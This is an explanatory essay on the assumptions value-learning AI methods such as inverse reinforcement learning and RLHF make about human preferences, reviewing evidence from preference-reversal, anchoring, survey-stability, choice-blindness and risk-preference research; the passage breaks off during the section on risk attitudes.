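# Do Humans Have Stable Preferences, and What Can an AI System Learn from Their Choices?

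## What does a machine assume when it learns preferences from choices?

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which an algorithm infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give chess as an example of a goal that is easy to write down: a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Nobody has a comparable rule for scrambling an egg or giving a helpful answer. But a system can record people's movements as they scramble an egg, or record which of two answers they think is better. An algorithm can then use those records to guess what they wanted.

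When a machine infers a person's preferences from choices, it relies on assumptions that come mostly from economics. These are that people have preferences, that the preferences exist before anyone asks about them, and that choices reveal them. Psychologists, philosophers and many economists doubt one or another of these assumptions, and any mistake in them carries over to the AI systems built on them. Here, the chooser is the person whose choices or ratings the system records, and the learner is the algorithm that infers preferences from them.

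### Rankings and utilities

A preference is one person's comparison of two things. Logicians usually start from a single relation, "at least as good as", and use it to define preference and indifference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. A person who finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as tea, is indifferent between them. If only the first is true, the person prefers tea.

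A chooser's preferences between pairs of options form a ranking only if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for every two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the chooser considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, the chooser also considers A at least as good as C.

The best-known argument for transitivity is that breaking it costs money. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay ten cents to swap coffee for tea, ten more to swap tea for cocoa, and ten more to swap cocoa for coffee, ending up with the coffee they started with and thirty cents less. People still break the rule. Imagined in a row, a thousand cups of coffee might start with one that has no sugar, with each later cup having one more grain than the cup before. Nobody can taste one grain, so a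 person may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups and yet much prefer the first cup to the last.

Completeness has fewer defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgments a person has but does not require a judgment about every pair of options. Lacking a judgment differs from being indifferent, since an indifferent person has compared the options and found them equally good. Options that a person neither ranks nor finds equally good are incomparable for that person.

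A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the chooser prefers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the chooser's preferences are complete and transitive. So a programmer who assigns a utility to every drink on a menu has assumed both conditions before looking at any data.

That theorem fixes only the order of the numbers, so 2 for tea and 1 for coffee represent the preference no better than 200 and 1. Decision theorists traditionally use gambles to measure the gaps between the numbers. Suppose someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's number is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Most value learning doesn't involve offering people such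 gambles, so the gaps have to come from somewhere else.

### What a purchase reveals

A customer at a café can afford tea or coffee, which are the same price, and buys tea. An economist would say the customer has revealed a preference for tea. Under the simplest version of this rule, A counts as at least as good as B for a person who has ever picked A when B was also available. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to the mind.

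Under Samuelson's definition, preferences are automatically complete. The customer has to order something, so every pair of drinks is ranked, including pairs about which the customer has no view. Most philosophers use "preference" to mean a judgment that explains the choice, and value learning needs this second sense too. An AI system has to act for people in situations that its records do not cover, and a summary of past orders alone gives no reason to expect any particular choice from a new menu.

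In the second sense, though, the purchase proves less. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of teaching notes, first assumes that a person maximizes some set of preferences, and only then uses their choices to learn about those preferences. The choices cannot also establish the assumption. Economists can test whether a set of choices is consistent by checking that nobody who picks A when B is available goes on to pick B and reject A from another set containing both. But even a failure of that test is hard to interpret. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a guest stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the guest leaves. The guest has picked tea over home and then home over tea, which fails the test, but the guest's opinion of tea need not have changed, because the second offer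 gave the guest new information about the friend.

### From behaviour to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward function, which gives each outcome or behaviour a number, and an algorithm finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner tries out a reward function, computes how someone maximizing it would act, and adjusts the function until that behaviour matches the observed behaviour as closely as possible. Ng and Russell noted that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well.

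The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe how engineers at Google Maps fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its routes scored 16–24% better on a measure of global route quality. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of the technique. A driver who takes the same road every day comes close to the ideal case for the method, because the driver has a clear goal, familiar options and a lot of practice.

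### Room for imperfect choices

Real choosers do not order their favourite drink every time. If the learner's model left no room for that, a single odd order would rule out the true reward function. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann choice model, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. It makes the probability of choosing option $c$ proportional to the exponential of its scaled utility:

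$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta U(c))$$

To get an actual probability, divide by the sum of the same expression over all the options. The number $\beta$ stands for how reliably the chooser picks the better option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the range: at zero the chooser picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity the chooser always picks the best. With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

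$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(U(A) - U(B)))}$$

Suppose tea has utility 2 and coffee utility 1, with $\beta = 1$. The chooser then orders tea with probability $\frac{\exp(2)}{\exp(2) + \exp(1)} \approx \frac{7.39}{10.11}$, or about 73% of the time. With $\beta = 5$ the figure would be above 99%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it would be 62%.

The learner can run the formula backwards to infer the gaps that would otherwise take gambles to measure. If someone orders tea 73 times in a hundred, the fitted gap is about 1. This treats how often a person chooses something as a measure of how strongly they prefer it, which is a substantial assumption. A person with a mild but perfectly steady taste for tea orders it every time, and the best-fitting gap grows without limit. The learner also can't separate the gap from $\beta$ on this evidence, because doubling one and halving the other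 leaves every probability the same.

The model also implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is on offer, a property that decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis defends this property for unrelated options but warns that it fails for similar ones. For example, if the café adds a second brand of coffee that nobody can tell from the first, again with utility 1, the predicted share of tea falls from 73% to 58%, although nobody has any new reason to give up tea.

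Economists and AI researchers use the same formula but tend to interpret its randomness differently. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust present it, the chooser always picks the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer can't see everything that affects the reward, such as a sore throat or a bad night. AI researchers more often use the formula to describe people who fall short of their best option. The 27 coffees in a hundred were therefore correct choices under the economists' interpretation and mistakes under the other, so a system that serves tea every day because tea has the higher utility would be either overruling good reasons or correcting errors.

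### How raters' choices train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the two-option model to chat assistants. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Developers take a language model that can already produce text and usually tune it on example answers that people have written.
2. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons.
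3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score. They adjust it until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the scores, gives the raters' actual picks as high a probability as possible.
4. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

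In the last step, the raters' preferences affect training only through the score. If 73 of a hundred raters preferred one answer to another, the reward model should score that answer about 1 higher (with $\beta$ set to 1), whether each rater was wavering or 73 were certain of one answer and 27 were certain of the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF both assume that a reward or utility function is a good model of what people prefer.

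### Russell's three principles

The computer scientist Stuart Russell built a general proposal for safe AI on the same idea. He objects to giving machines fixed objectives, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

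Russell and his colleagues make this precise as an assistance game between a person and a robot. The robot tries to maximize the person's payoff function, which only the person knows in the basic version. The robot starts with a probability for each payoff function the person might have and updates those probabilities as the two interact. Russell mentions extensions to people who choose imperfectly or don't know their own preferences, and he lists changing preferences as an open problem.

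Under the second principle, the robot is uncertain about which payoff function is the right one. Each candidate function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks all the outcomes. The robot can therefore be unsure whether someone prefers tea or coffee without allowing for the possibility that the person doesn't rank them at all, even as equal.

### Tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday

Suppose a man orders tea at a café on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. The menu and prices are the same on both days, and the learner's log records only the drinks. At least five explanations could fit his choices.

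1. He made a random error. He likes tea better and pressed the wrong button on Tuesday.
2. His preference changed. Economists have explained such changes by habit, by imitation of other people and by much else.
3. His preference is uncertain. He has a ranking but does not fully know it, perhaps because he has never tasted this café's coffee, and he is finding out.
4. He has no ranking. The merits of the two drinks do not fit on one scale for him, but he has to drink something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a starker example, a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse.
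5. He formed a preference in answering. On Monday the barista asked whether he wanted something soothing, and on Tuesday whether he needed waking up. Some psychologists hold that people often construct their overall preferences in this way, at the moment someone elicits them.

Each of the five explanations can produce the two orders, but what a system should do when it has to bring him a drink on Wednesday depends on which one is correct. The probabilities below come from simple versions of these explanations, with a utility gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$ wherever the Boltzmann model applies.

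| Explanation | Chance of tea, then coffee | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Random error, tea better on both days | 0.73 × 0.27 = 20% | Tea |
| Preference reversed overnight | 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% | Coffee |
| Uncertain preference, tries each drink once | 100% | Whichever he liked on tasting |
| No ranking, tosses a coin | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | Either |
| Preference follows the barista's question | 100% | Depends on the question |

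Picking the row with the highest number would be a mistake, because the figures depend on details that the log does not contain. If the man with no ranking has a habit of alternating, his row also rises to 100%. The first row does not favour tea over coffee, since a coffee lover who slipped on Monday gives the same 20%. A preference that may change every day can fit any sequence of orders, so a good fit is very little evidence for it.

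A learner that fits the Boltzmann model with one fixed utility per drink would still infer indifference, which is not one of the five explanations. Under that model, one order of each drink is most probable when the two utilities are equal.

Recording more days would help with some of this. Twenty coffees in a row after Monday's tea would suggest a change of taste, while scattered single coffees among the teas would look more like error. But however long the log runs, a man who tosses a coin because he has no ranking leaves the same kind of record as a man who tosses it because he is indifferent. And if the man's order depends on what the barista asks, a log without the questions will not show it. Testing for this requires varying the question while keeping the drinks the same.

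## Do people form preferences only when asked?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people have preferences before they are asked by varying the question while keeping the options the same. If people already have a ranking, it should not depend on the wording of the options (description invariance) or the method of asking for the ranking (procedure invariance). The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) points out in *The Construction of Preference* that without both kinds of stability, no utility function can represent what a person wants.

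Slovic concluded from several decades of these tests that people often construct their preferences instead of revealing them. A constructed preference is a ranking that a person forms while answering, partly in response to how the question is asked. Slovic borrows a comparison from two colleagues, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. A preference might be like body temperature, which people measure with some error, or like the multiplication table, which they already know. Or it might be like a pitch in baseball, which is neither a ball nor a strike until the umpire calls it.

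The evidence for this is that people's answers shift in a direction psychologists can predict from the question, which random mistakes would not explain. The answers still shift when people concentrate and have money at stake, and some people stand by their answers even after hearing the inconsistency explained. In their 2006 book *The Construction of Preference*, which shares its title with Slovic's article, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people build their preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. Slovic applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgery and gambles, which leaves out routine choices such as a regular customer's morning tea.

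### The safe bet and the long shot

The best-known evidence comes from gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with the same or nearly the same average payout. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payout of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

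The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But in 83% of the cases where students had chosen the safe bet, they asked more for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. This pattern is called preference reversal.

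In another experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. In a further one, 14 students received long individual instruction, gave answers in three rounds in which they could change their minds, and then played the bets for money on a roulette wheel.

| Experiment | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
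|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is the share of choices that went to the bet named first. Students made fewer of the predicted reversals when they gave buying prices, because they overpriced the long shots less.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless mistakes could explain the reversals. Their model assumes that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$, has the same true preference in both tasks, and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, at one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. The observed frequencies then determine $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25, when $p = 0.5$. The three experiments required values between 0.27 and 0.32, so the model can't fit them exactly. Even at $p = 0.5$, where it comes closest, the model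 predicts that both directions of reversal will be equally common, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses. The students also rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent, so indifference doesn't explain the result either.

Fixed error rates are a crude model of noise, and economists have since tried better ones. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by combining random choice with an effect of how people are asked to respond. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) allowed each person's preferences to be probabilistic and still found a gap between choosing and pricing, although answers within each task were fairly regular. An AI system that saw only choices or only prices could therefore fit a utility function to them and have no sign that the other task would give different answers.

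After the real-money experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the students and pressed them to remove their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after hearing that an experimenter could take their points through a cycle of trades, and two refused to change anything.

In a transcript released by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points, the most it could pay, and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein walked him through the trades: he buys the long shot from her for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet he prefers, and sells that back to her for 401. This leaves her 149 points ahead, and she can repeat the trades. The student saw the problem at once and laughed. But he thought that cutting his price to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational", and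 that he would still be happier playing the safe bet.

Most of the students revised something. They could have had a preference and misreported it, or they could have been building a new one under pressure from an experimenter. The interviews don't show which, because trying to persuade the students was another way of asking them.

Casino gamblers playing with their own money also often chose one bet but put a higher price on another. Slovic describes a study at the Four Queens in Las Vegas, where each chip was worth 25 cents. The safe bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

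In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen ways in which it might be an artefact, including weak incentives, confusion, bargaining habits and the fact that psychologists had run the experiments, and then controlled for them. When students had nothing at stake, 56% of choices of the safe bet ended in a reversal, compared with 70% when they played for money. But fewer students chose the safe bet when money was at stake, and these reversals stayed at about a quarter of all choices, so the common claim that incentives made matters worse overstates the result. The effect still survived their controls, and Grether and Plott wrote that it suggested "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices".

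Other economists raised the payoffs or put the cash on the desk in front of people, and the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, they disappeared only in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

### Why choosing and pricing disagree

People seem to focus on different features of a bet when they choose than when they set a price. In the 1971 experiment with buying prices, the size of the possible losses strongly predicted which bet students chose, but not their prices. The size of the possible win predicted their prices but had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.03). When people price an attractive bet, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. They have no such starting point when choosing between two bets, and can compare them feature by feature.

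Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, turned this into a general theory. They distinguished choosing from matching, in which a person adjusts one number until two options are equally good. Pricing a bet is a kind of matching, because the person looks for a sum of money as good as the bet. They hypothesized that people give the more important attribute more weight in choosing than in matching.

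One test asked people about two road safety programmes. One would save more lives but cost $55 million, and the other would save fewer lives for much less money. When asked to choose, 67% of people took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that made the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who filled in $40 million as the cost of the programme that saved more lives, for example, should reject it at $55 million. These answers implied that only 4% favoured that programme.

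Changing the weight a person gives to probability can reverse their preference between two bets. If we ignore the losses, and the person prices each bet by multiplying its chance of winning by its prize, the long shot scores 0.33 × 16 = 5.28 and the safe bet 0.99 × 4 = 3.96, so the long shot gets the higher price. If the same person gives probability twice the weight when choosing, by squaring it, the long shot's score drops to 0.33² × 16 = 1.74, while the safe bet's barely changes, to 0.99² × 4 = 3.92. The person then chooses the safe bet, even though they like money as much as before and made no mistake in either calculation.

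Asking people to price an option also draws their attention to its payoff, because both are in dollars. Psychologists call this scale compatibility. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-monetary, such as a week of free films or a dinner for two. The effect also occurs without risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

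To find what caused the reversals, the same researchers took a sum of money between a person's two prices and had the person choose between that sum and each bet. Someone who prices the long shot at $6 but would rather have $5 than play it has priced it too high relative to their choice. Only about 10% of the reversals came from intransitive choices. The rest arose because people valued the same bet differently when choosing than when pricing, and overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two thirds of all the reversals.

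Slovic warns against treating choices as the true preference and prices as a distortion of it. "Overpriced" only means priced higher than the person's choices would support, and choices have their own bias towards the most important attribute. In one of his earlier studies, people first adjusted pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they considered them equal. When they chose between these options in a later session, they should have had no preference, but they tended to take the one that was better on the more important attribute.

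The pattern also appears outside casinos. In a study Slovic describes, 41% of people picked cleaner air over a better computer and then put a higher cash value on the computer. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing than when naming money values, with rating scales in between. An AI system may therefore infer a different ranking if it asks people to pick the better of two answers than if it asks them to score each one.

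Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found results that did not fit the theory of changing weights. They proposed instead that people keep the same scales for probability and money but combine them differently, roughly adding them to rate how attractive a bet is and multiplying them to price it.

If Mellers and colleagues are right, these people did have stable preferences of a sort. They preferred $16 to $4 and a 99% chance to a 33% chance, however anyone asked, but they had no fixed rate for trading the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Preference reversal is therefore good evidence that no single ranking of the bets governs both tasks. It doesn't prove that no ranking existed, because choosing, pricing or both could have distorted it. But anyone who claims there was one has to say which task to trust, and the experiments don't show which.

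### Prices from a Social Security number

If people have no fixed sense of how much money a product is worth to them, an irrelevant number might determine what they will pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay, under rules that could lead to a real purchase.

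Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, and students in the bottom fifth offered about $16. But nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. The digits changed how much students offered overall but not how they ranked similar products, which explains the paper's title.

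Shoppers may not know what a keyboard costs, so the researchers also used something with no market price, an unpleasant noise played through headphones. They first asked some people whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The people asked about 50 cents then demanded about 60 cents on average for further listening, while those asked about 10 cents demanded about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, so someone who saw only one person's answers would think that person had a definite view of what their time was worth.

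Later studies have found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very little effect on the prices people gave for ordinary goods and none on those for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and found a smaller effect that chance could explain. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and found a moderate effect overall. So irrelevant numbers probably do affect the prices people give, but the threefold gap for the keyboard is a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

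It also matters whether people take the number as a hint. A shopper who thinks a suggested price reflects the going rate has learned about the market, but their taste for the product has not changed. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) made it obvious that their number was random, and it had no detectable effect on the price a large group of people asked for a bottle of wine.

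Even in the original experiments, students already had many of their preferences before they were asked. They preferred the keyboard to the trackball before anyone mentioned their Social Security numbers. The experiments are evidence only that students came up with the exact dollar amount when asked, and few people would expect to have one ready.

### Opinions that may not exist

Political surveys raised a more basic doubt about whether some people had any view to report. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen sides by coin toss.

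On one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 ones. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further apart over four years than over two. Converse inferred that a minority held a fixed opinion and everyone else was answering more or less at random. Researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter a non-attitude.

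Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, read such data the opposite way, arguing that most people have quite stable positions and that vague questions produce unreliable reports of them. Once he corrected for that unreliability, opinions looked far steadier.

A simplified example shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Suppose opinion is evenly split between two sides. If 30% of people have a fixed view and 70% choose a side at random each time, 65% will give the same answer in two interviews, which matches Converse's thirteen in twenty. The result is also 65% if everyone has a fixed view but misreports it about 23% of the time. A third interview doesn't help, since both accounts predict that 47.5% will give the same answer all three times. With a fourth interview, the predictions differ only slightly: 39% give the same answer every time under the first account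 and 36% under the second.

Converse's finding is the most direct evidence here that some people had no preference at all, but it depends on a model of how people answer. A model that assumes everyone has an opinion but sometimes misreports it can fit much the same data. The choice of model makes a large practical difference, because averaging many answers from one person would recover an opinion they had misreported, but if they had answered at random, it would produce an opinion that nobody holds.

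### The swapped photographs

People can usually explain their choices, which seems like good evidence that they had a preference beforehand. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

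People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of the swapped rounds, or about a quarter if we count rounds where they later claimed to have suspected something. In the rest, people explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as confident and specific as the ones they gave for their real choices. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

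This is weaker evidence against preferences than it first appears, because the participants may well have preferred one face when they chose it and then forgotten which, especially as nothing depended on the answer. The trick does undermine their explanations, since people can give fluent reasons for a choice whether or not those reasons played any part in it. A later experiment comes closer to showing that preferences are constructed. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2014), people chose again between the same faces, and those who had accepted a swap became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected, apparently in part because they believed they had preferred it.

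### Building an answer from memory

None of these experiments shows what people do in the seconds before they answer. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) set out one detailed proposal, query theory, in *Aspects of Endowment*. They use it to explain why people who own a mug typically ask at least twice as much to sell it as people without one would pay for it.

1. The person turns the question into smaller questions to memory, such as "Why would I keep the mug?" and "Why would I rather have the money?"
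2. They take these one at a time, and the situation decides which comes first. Owners begin with reasons to keep the mug, and people without one begin with reasons to take the money.
3. Recalling the first set of reasons makes the second set harder to recall, so the first question brings back more.
4. The person bases the value on whatever has come to mind.

Suppose an owner and a non-owner each have four reasons in memory for having the mug and four for having the money. If the first question brings back all four reasons and the second only two, the owner weighs four reasons for the mug against two for the money, while the non-owner weighs two for the mug against four for the money. They put different prices on the mug even though they have the same reasons in memory.

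Johnson and colleagues tested the theory by changing the order in which people listed their reasons. When they had owners first list reasons for taking the money, and non-owners first list reasons for having the mug, the gap between their prices disappeared. They also produced a similar gap among people who didn't own the mug by changing only the order. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between thoughts and prices, because the experimenters set the order.

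On this theory, people construct preferences in a weaker sense than the example of the umpire's pitch suggested, because their reasons were already in memory and the question affected which ones entered the answer. The theory also explains the man at the café if the barista's question influenced what he ordered. He need not have been lying or guessing on either day. He also has a real preference, meaning the one he would reach if he recalled all his reasons, only if those reasons would lead him to the same answer in any order.

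Some people apparently do form preferences only when asked. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010) offered 898 Americans a choice between otherwise identical products, one of which carried a surcharge for its carbon emissions. Republicans and independents were less likely to choose that product when the surcharge was called a tax instead of an offset, while Democrats' choices were much the same under either name.

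## Which preferences stay the same over time and across ways of asking?

A preference can be stable over time without being stable across ways of asking about it, and the reverse is also possible. A student might choose a safe bet over a long shot every year, but every year put a higher price on the long shot. The student's answers would be consistent over time, but they wouldn't give a single ranking of the two bets.

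### Practice, incentives and feedback

The economist Charles Plott, who with Grether had tried and failed to get rid of preference reversals in 1979, later argued that such results were compatible with stable preferences. His discovered preference hypothesis, set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), is that people have consistent preferences but have to learn how to act on them, a process he described in three stages.

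1. In an unfamiliar task, people act on impulse, and irrelevant features of the task can sway them.
2. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices settle down and come to reflect what they want.
3. People begin to expect others to choose sensibly too, and take this into account.

On this view, students who price bets for an hour are still in the first stage. The hypothesis fits the market experiments in which reversals disappeared.

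In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List studied the effect of years of trading practice by comparing 74 dealers with 74 ordinary visitors at a sports card show. He gave each person one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia of similar value, chosen at random, and then let them swap it for the other.

If people are randomly given one of two items and owning an item doesn't affect how much they like it, about half should want to swap, however popular each item is. For example, if 80 of 100 people prefer the first item, about 10 of the 50 who receive it will want to swap, as will about 40 of the 50 who receive the other, for a total of 50. In List's experiment, about 45% of the dealers swapped, but only about 23% of the visitors did. The visitors showed the endowment effect, a tendency to value something more because one owns it. Visitors who traded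 more often showed less of it.

People who hate parting with their belongings may not become dealers, so List's comparison doesn't prove that practice made the difference. Better evidence comes from a later experiment in which, according to the news site PsyPost, researchers paid people with little trading experience to trade on eBay for two months. Their endowment effect shrank, and selling things produced less activity than before in a brain area often associated with pain. This is a problem for Plott's view, because if trading makes selling less painful, it may have changed people's preferences and not just uncovered them.

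Engelmann and Hollard (2010) suggested that the visitors held on to their items more because they were unsure about trading, for example whether the other party was offering a bad deal (trade uncertainty), than because they were unsure which item was better (choice uncertainty). They made some people give up their items in a series of exchanges, and afterwards those people no longer held on to whatever they had been given. So List's visitors may have known which item they preferred and kept the other one anyway. This supports the idea that they had preferences, but it also means that market experience may teach people about trading without teaching them anything about their own tastes.

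Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) raised a more basic objection in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* They had people buy and sell lottery tickets in repeated auctions. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, as Plott would expect, but people also moved their bids towards the last auction's closing price. Someone who is discovering how much they like a lottery with known odds has no obvious reason to follow the market price. The market may therefore have given them a price they did not have before.

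Plott's hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it doesn't specify how much practice is enough, so anyone who remains inconsistent might just need more. Even if it is right about traders, most people choose a career, a house or an operation only a few times in their lives, and they never find out how the alternative would have turned out.

### Liking something on first contact

Some preferences seem to need no practice. Simonson (2008), a marketing researcher, argued in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* that people have inherent preferences, which do not depend on context and can stay dormant until they encounter the right object. A hotel guest may not know whether to ask for a soft, medium or firm pillow, and a label could easily sway the answer. But once the guest lies down, some pillows will feel more comfortable than others. Simonson thought people could have such preferences even for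 products not yet invented.

He expected inherent preferences to matter most when people experience an object directly and have little to compare it with. Psychologists tend to study the opposite case, in which people read descriptions of unfamiliar options side by side. *The Synthesis of Preference Bridging Behavioral Decision Research and Marketing Science*, a commentary on his article, summarizes his complaint that researchers have exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, often by using methods that maximize the chance of finding such effects.

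Experimenters who want to show that wording matters will pick questions where it does, so we can't tell from a long list of successful demonstrations how often wording matters in ordinary life.

Simonson's positive claim is harder to assess. In the reply *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), defenders of constructed preferences objected that the meaning of "inherent" was unclear. They also argued that context affects both how much people expect to enjoy something and how much they do enjoy it. If so, a guest who likes the pillow may be responding partly to the expensive hotel. The guest's reaction would be good evidence of an inherent preference only if it were the same in a cheap hotel, or if someone could have predicted it from facts about the guest, such as a habit of sleeping on one side.

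According to the reply, a preference can also be stable even if people construct it when asked. Someone who works out an answer from the same memories and cues each time will keep getting the same answer.

### Attitudes to risk

The largest body of evidence on stability over time concerns risk. Researchers measure how willing people are to take risks, then measure again later. The retest correlation is 1 if people's scores keep the same relative positions and 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second. It would still be 1 if everyone became more cautious by the same amount.

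In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day on 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires about people's willingness to take risks. Others asked how often people did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. The rest were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst, and most of these were played for money. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

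In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (2025), Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues later pooled data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. They estimated each measure's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not due to random error.

| Type of measure | Retest correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
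|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires about willingness to take risks | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reports of how often people do risky things | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

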